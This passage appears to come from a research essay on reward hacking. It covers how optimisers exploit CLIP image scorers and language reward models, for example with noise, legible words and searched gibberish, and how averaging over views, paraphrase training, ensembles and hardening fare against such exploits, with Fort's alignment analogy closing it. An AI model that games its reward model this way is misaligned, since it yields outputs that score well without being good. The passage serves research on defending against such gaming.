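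Ordinary CLIP also has a simpler flaw, which is that adding noise can raise an image's score. This may help explain why so many exploits look like static. Ganz and Elad blended increasing amounts of random noise into well-edited photographs, and CLIP scored the noisier versions higher up to a noise share of about 45%. (Their discussion treats the blending number as the share of noise, though their printed formula makes it the share of the picture.) CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. A search against ordinary CLIP may therefore gain a little from adding noise, even before it finds a specific pattern to exploit.

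They also attacked both scorers with changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value. Ordinary CLIP gave well-edited photographs an average of 0.303 and pure noise 0.203. After the attack, the noise scored 0.304, slightly above the photographs' original score. With CLIP-JEM, the attack raised the noise only from 0.091 to 0.096, and the photographs stayed near 0.2. But the attack is small and resembles the ones in CLIP-JEM's training. A long search with no limit on its changes would be a harder test.

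Hardening also doesn't prevent some exploits, including the written words that still appeared in CLIPAG's pictures. A legible word is a large feature that small pixel changes can't remove, so training against such changes is unlikely to discourage it.

### When averaging works for other scorers

The condition for a useful crop or warp carries over to other reward models: the alterations must preserve an answer's true value and disturb the exploit. To make this more exact, treat a score as the sum of two parts:

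R(y) = V(y) + H(y)

V is the score that the answer y deserves, and H is the extra score it gets from an exploit. Averaging over random alterations replaces each part with its own average, so the effect depends on how much of each part remains. Suppose an honest answer has V = 0.6 and H = 0, and an exploit has V = 0.2 and H = 0.7.

| What survives the alterations | Honest answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
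| No alterations | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 95% of the value, 30% of the exploit | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 95% of the value, 95% of the exploit | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 40% of the value, 30% of the exploit | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The second row corresponds to a crop that keeps the cat but breaks up a pixel pattern. The third corresponds to a written word that stays legible in every crop. In the last row, the alterations are so harsh that they also destroy most of the answer's value, just as very small crops cut out most of a large cat.

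A language reward model scores written answers to questions, and the natural way to alter an answer is to reword it. A program could paraphrase each answer several ways and average the scores. This should work against exploits that depend on an exact string of characters. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that such exploits exist. A search can find meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scores above GPT-5's answers, although random meaningless text scores badly. The text found by search is the closest counterpart in language to a drawing that CLIP rates highly but nobody can recognise.

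Rewording should do much less against length or flattery, since a paraphrase of a long, flattering answer is usually still long and flattering. It would also damage some good answers. A poem can lose most of its value in paraphrase, and a program may stop working if the rewording changes its code.

Another problem with rewording is that it can improve the answer, whereas cropping can't turn a scribble into a cat. A language model asked to paraphrase a muddled answer may return a clear one, and the average score would then reward the paraphraser's work. Mechanical changes, such as adding spaces around punctuation, avoid this problem but disrupt fewer exploits.

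Training a chat assistant on the averaged score would also soon adapt it to rewording. The training will favour whatever still scores well when paraphrased, just as random warps favoured doodles that still worked when people redrew them.

### Testing reward models with rewordings

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measured how easily such changes disrupt reward models. It used RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, and altered the questions and answers in 28 ways that should leave the right choice unchanged. Some alterations were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated ordinary noise, including paraphrases by a language model, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group was specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in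 a program.

Leading reward models lost accuracy under all three kinds of alteration, sometimes falling below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, a pattern that careful readers might miss. Swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, evidently because it had learned to reward the box.

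Wu and colleagues then tried two ways of training on paraphrases. The first adds them to the training data. The second penalizes the model whenever it scores an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table shows accuracy on the original questions, then on the altered ones.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty for different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
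| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on the two chat subsets. Extra data helped less, perhaps because it only trains the model to get each version right, while the penalty applies directly to the gap between them.

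However, a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean a better model. On the safety questions, the model trained with the penalty dropped 5.8 points after the alterations, compared with 9.2 for the standard model, but it was less accurate than the standard model both before and after them. On the other three subsets, it scored 2 to 4 points lower than the standard model on the original questions and 3 to 4 points higher on the altered ones.

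Training on paraphrases also helped with alterations the model had never trained on. The loss under these other alterations fell from 15.9 points to 8.3 for chat questions and from 21.9 to 16.6 for reasoning questions. For reasoning questions, however, the loss under paraphrasing itself rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. The improvement on other alterations is encouraging because nobody can list every exploit in advance. The model seems to have learned to rely less on surface form in general.

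These tests all use fixed alterations that were not chosen to fool a particular model. Wu and colleagues expect alterations found by a search to do more damage. Their closest test of this uses the reward models to improve a language model's answers. Answers produced with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those produced with the standard one, a modest gain given that 50% would mean no difference.

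Later methods for hardening reward models have a similar gap in their evidence. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare its training method with others. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final vector that turns a reward model's internal state into a score, which needs far less computation than retraining. It tests the edited models against known exploits, but not against a language model trained to maximize their scores. CLIP's record against unguarded searches suggests the second test is much harder.

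### When a language model writes the drawing

Language models that write SVG code combine the two cases, because their answers are text but an image model scores the result. Neither augmented views nor a hardened image scorer would have stopped the exploit in Ansah's Kaggle entry, because most of the reward was for correct formatting, not the picture. Multiplying the parts of the reward would work better than adding them, because the reward for a blank page in perfect format would then be only its similarity to the prompt.

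Exploits of the image scorer could spread further under reinforcement learning than in CLIPDraw. CLIPDraw starts each drawing from scratch, so an exploit found for one prompt is lost when the run ends. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model that writes the code, so an exploit learned on one prompt can turn up in its drawings for any other prompt.

Views also add comparatively little computation here, because writing thousands of characters of SVG with a language model takes far more than a few extra passes through CLIP. Ansah's training method compares several answers to the same prompt, so all of them should get the same random views, for the same reason as candidates in an evolutionary search.

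### Many models or many views

Developers often average the scores of an ensemble of reward models. This removes exploits that depend on the quirks of one model, such as a pattern that scores highly with one CLIP model but not another, whereas averaging over views removes exploits that depend on how the input happens to be arranged. Neither method removes an exploit that works on every model in every view, such as a written word.

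An ensemble also gives little protection if the attacker can search against all its members at once. In the NIGHTS experiments, DreamSim, which combines the outputs of three image encoders, agreed with people on 96.2% of questions, more than any single hardened model. When Croce and colleagues attacked it with changes of at most 4/255 per value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. The best single hardened model scored 95.0% and kept 87.2% under attack. None of DreamSim's encoders was hardened, so one small change could fool all three.

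Results for language models are less extreme. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) cites earlier work in which, according to its title, reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning the exploitation of a reward model during training.

With a fixed number of encoder passes per step, a developer must choose between more views and more models. Eight passes could cover eight views with one model or four views with each of two models. Halving the number of views per step does little harm over a long run, because fresh views accumulate. The second model can also catch exploits that no number of views would remove. It should be trained on different data from the first, so that the two share fewer weaknesses.

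### A small version of the alignment problem?

Stanislav Fort has argued that adversarial examples in vision are a small version of the AI alignment problem. In both cases, people try to teach a machine something they know but can't write down, such as what a cat looks like or what makes an action good, and the machine usually agrees with them on ordinary examples. The remaining errors are rare enough that random testing almost never finds one, but there are still enough of them that a deliberate search finds them easily. Vision is the easier problem and has established tests, so Fort thinks researchers should solve it first. If they can't, the prospects for solving alignment look poor.

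Fort doesn't think adversarial training is the solution, because it finds and corrects errors one at a time and there are far too many possible errors for that to work. Fort looks instead to human vision, which small pixel changes don't seem to fool in the same way.

Some critics accept the comparison but doubt that work on vision will apply to reward models. Most research on adversarial training concerns pixel changes below a fixed size. An AI system searching for ways to raise its reward has no such limit, and nobody can list everything it might try. Training against known errors may also just make the system more capable without fixing the unknown ones.

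A commenter on *ironing out the squiggles*, a LessWrong post about adversarial examples, suggests that human values may already have adversarial examples. If so, a reward model that copied human judgement perfectly would still have exploits. Drawings are an easier case, because a sketch counts by definition as a cat if a person sees a cat in it.

In another reply to Fort, a commenter pointed out that Fort's way of making an image match a prompt, by averaging CLIP's gradient over random alterations, was nearly the same as how people made art with VQGAN and CLIP in 2021. Some of them also blacked out everything outside a random rectangle. Like Fort's use of several resolutions, this pushes the search towards large structures and away from uniform texture.

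The reply weakens one piece of evidence for the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed, though it doesn't refute Fort's argument. Their classifier stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. Part of the case for it was that a search against it produced recognisable pictures. But CLIP artists had been getting recognisable pictures for years from a model with no defence, just by averaging over views.

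Later tests confirmed that recognisable pictures were a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues, who examined this defence in 2024, used pixel changes of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier was right on 89% of unaltered images and on 62% after the standard suite of attacks. Each refinement of the attack lowered the figure:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy left |
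|---|---|
| Standard suite | 62% |
| Simple gradient attack with 500 steps | 54% |
| Search against a version that averages its layers | 33% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random alterations | 28% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. These figures are corrected. An earlier version of their report overstated the damage because of a bug, found by Fort, that allowed changes ten times too large.

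Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust models often have readable gradients, but that readable gradients don't prove a model is robust. In the CLIPAG paper, Ganz and Elad had cited their own earlier work as showing that each property implies the other. The broken defence is a clear counterexample to the claim that readable gradients imply robustness.

This hardly matters for a drawing program, which needs gradients that lead to recognisable pictures, and Zhang and colleagues say that the multi-resolution method is useful for making and editing images. It matters much more for a reward model, because a long enough search may find exploits that the readable gradient doesn't point to.

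Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who broke the defence, presents adversarial machine learning as a cautionary tale in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025) extends the warning to language models, pointing out that most new defences in vision failed when properly tested, often against attacks that already existed when the defences came out.

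One of the tests that exposed Fort's multi-resolution defence would suit reward models too. The tester retrains the last layer of the scorer so that every input has an exploit nearby, then runs the same search that failed to find exploits in the original. If the search misses the planted exploits, its earlier failure is weak evidence that the original scorer is robust. The attack used in the original evaluation of Fort's defence found only 60% of the planted exploits.
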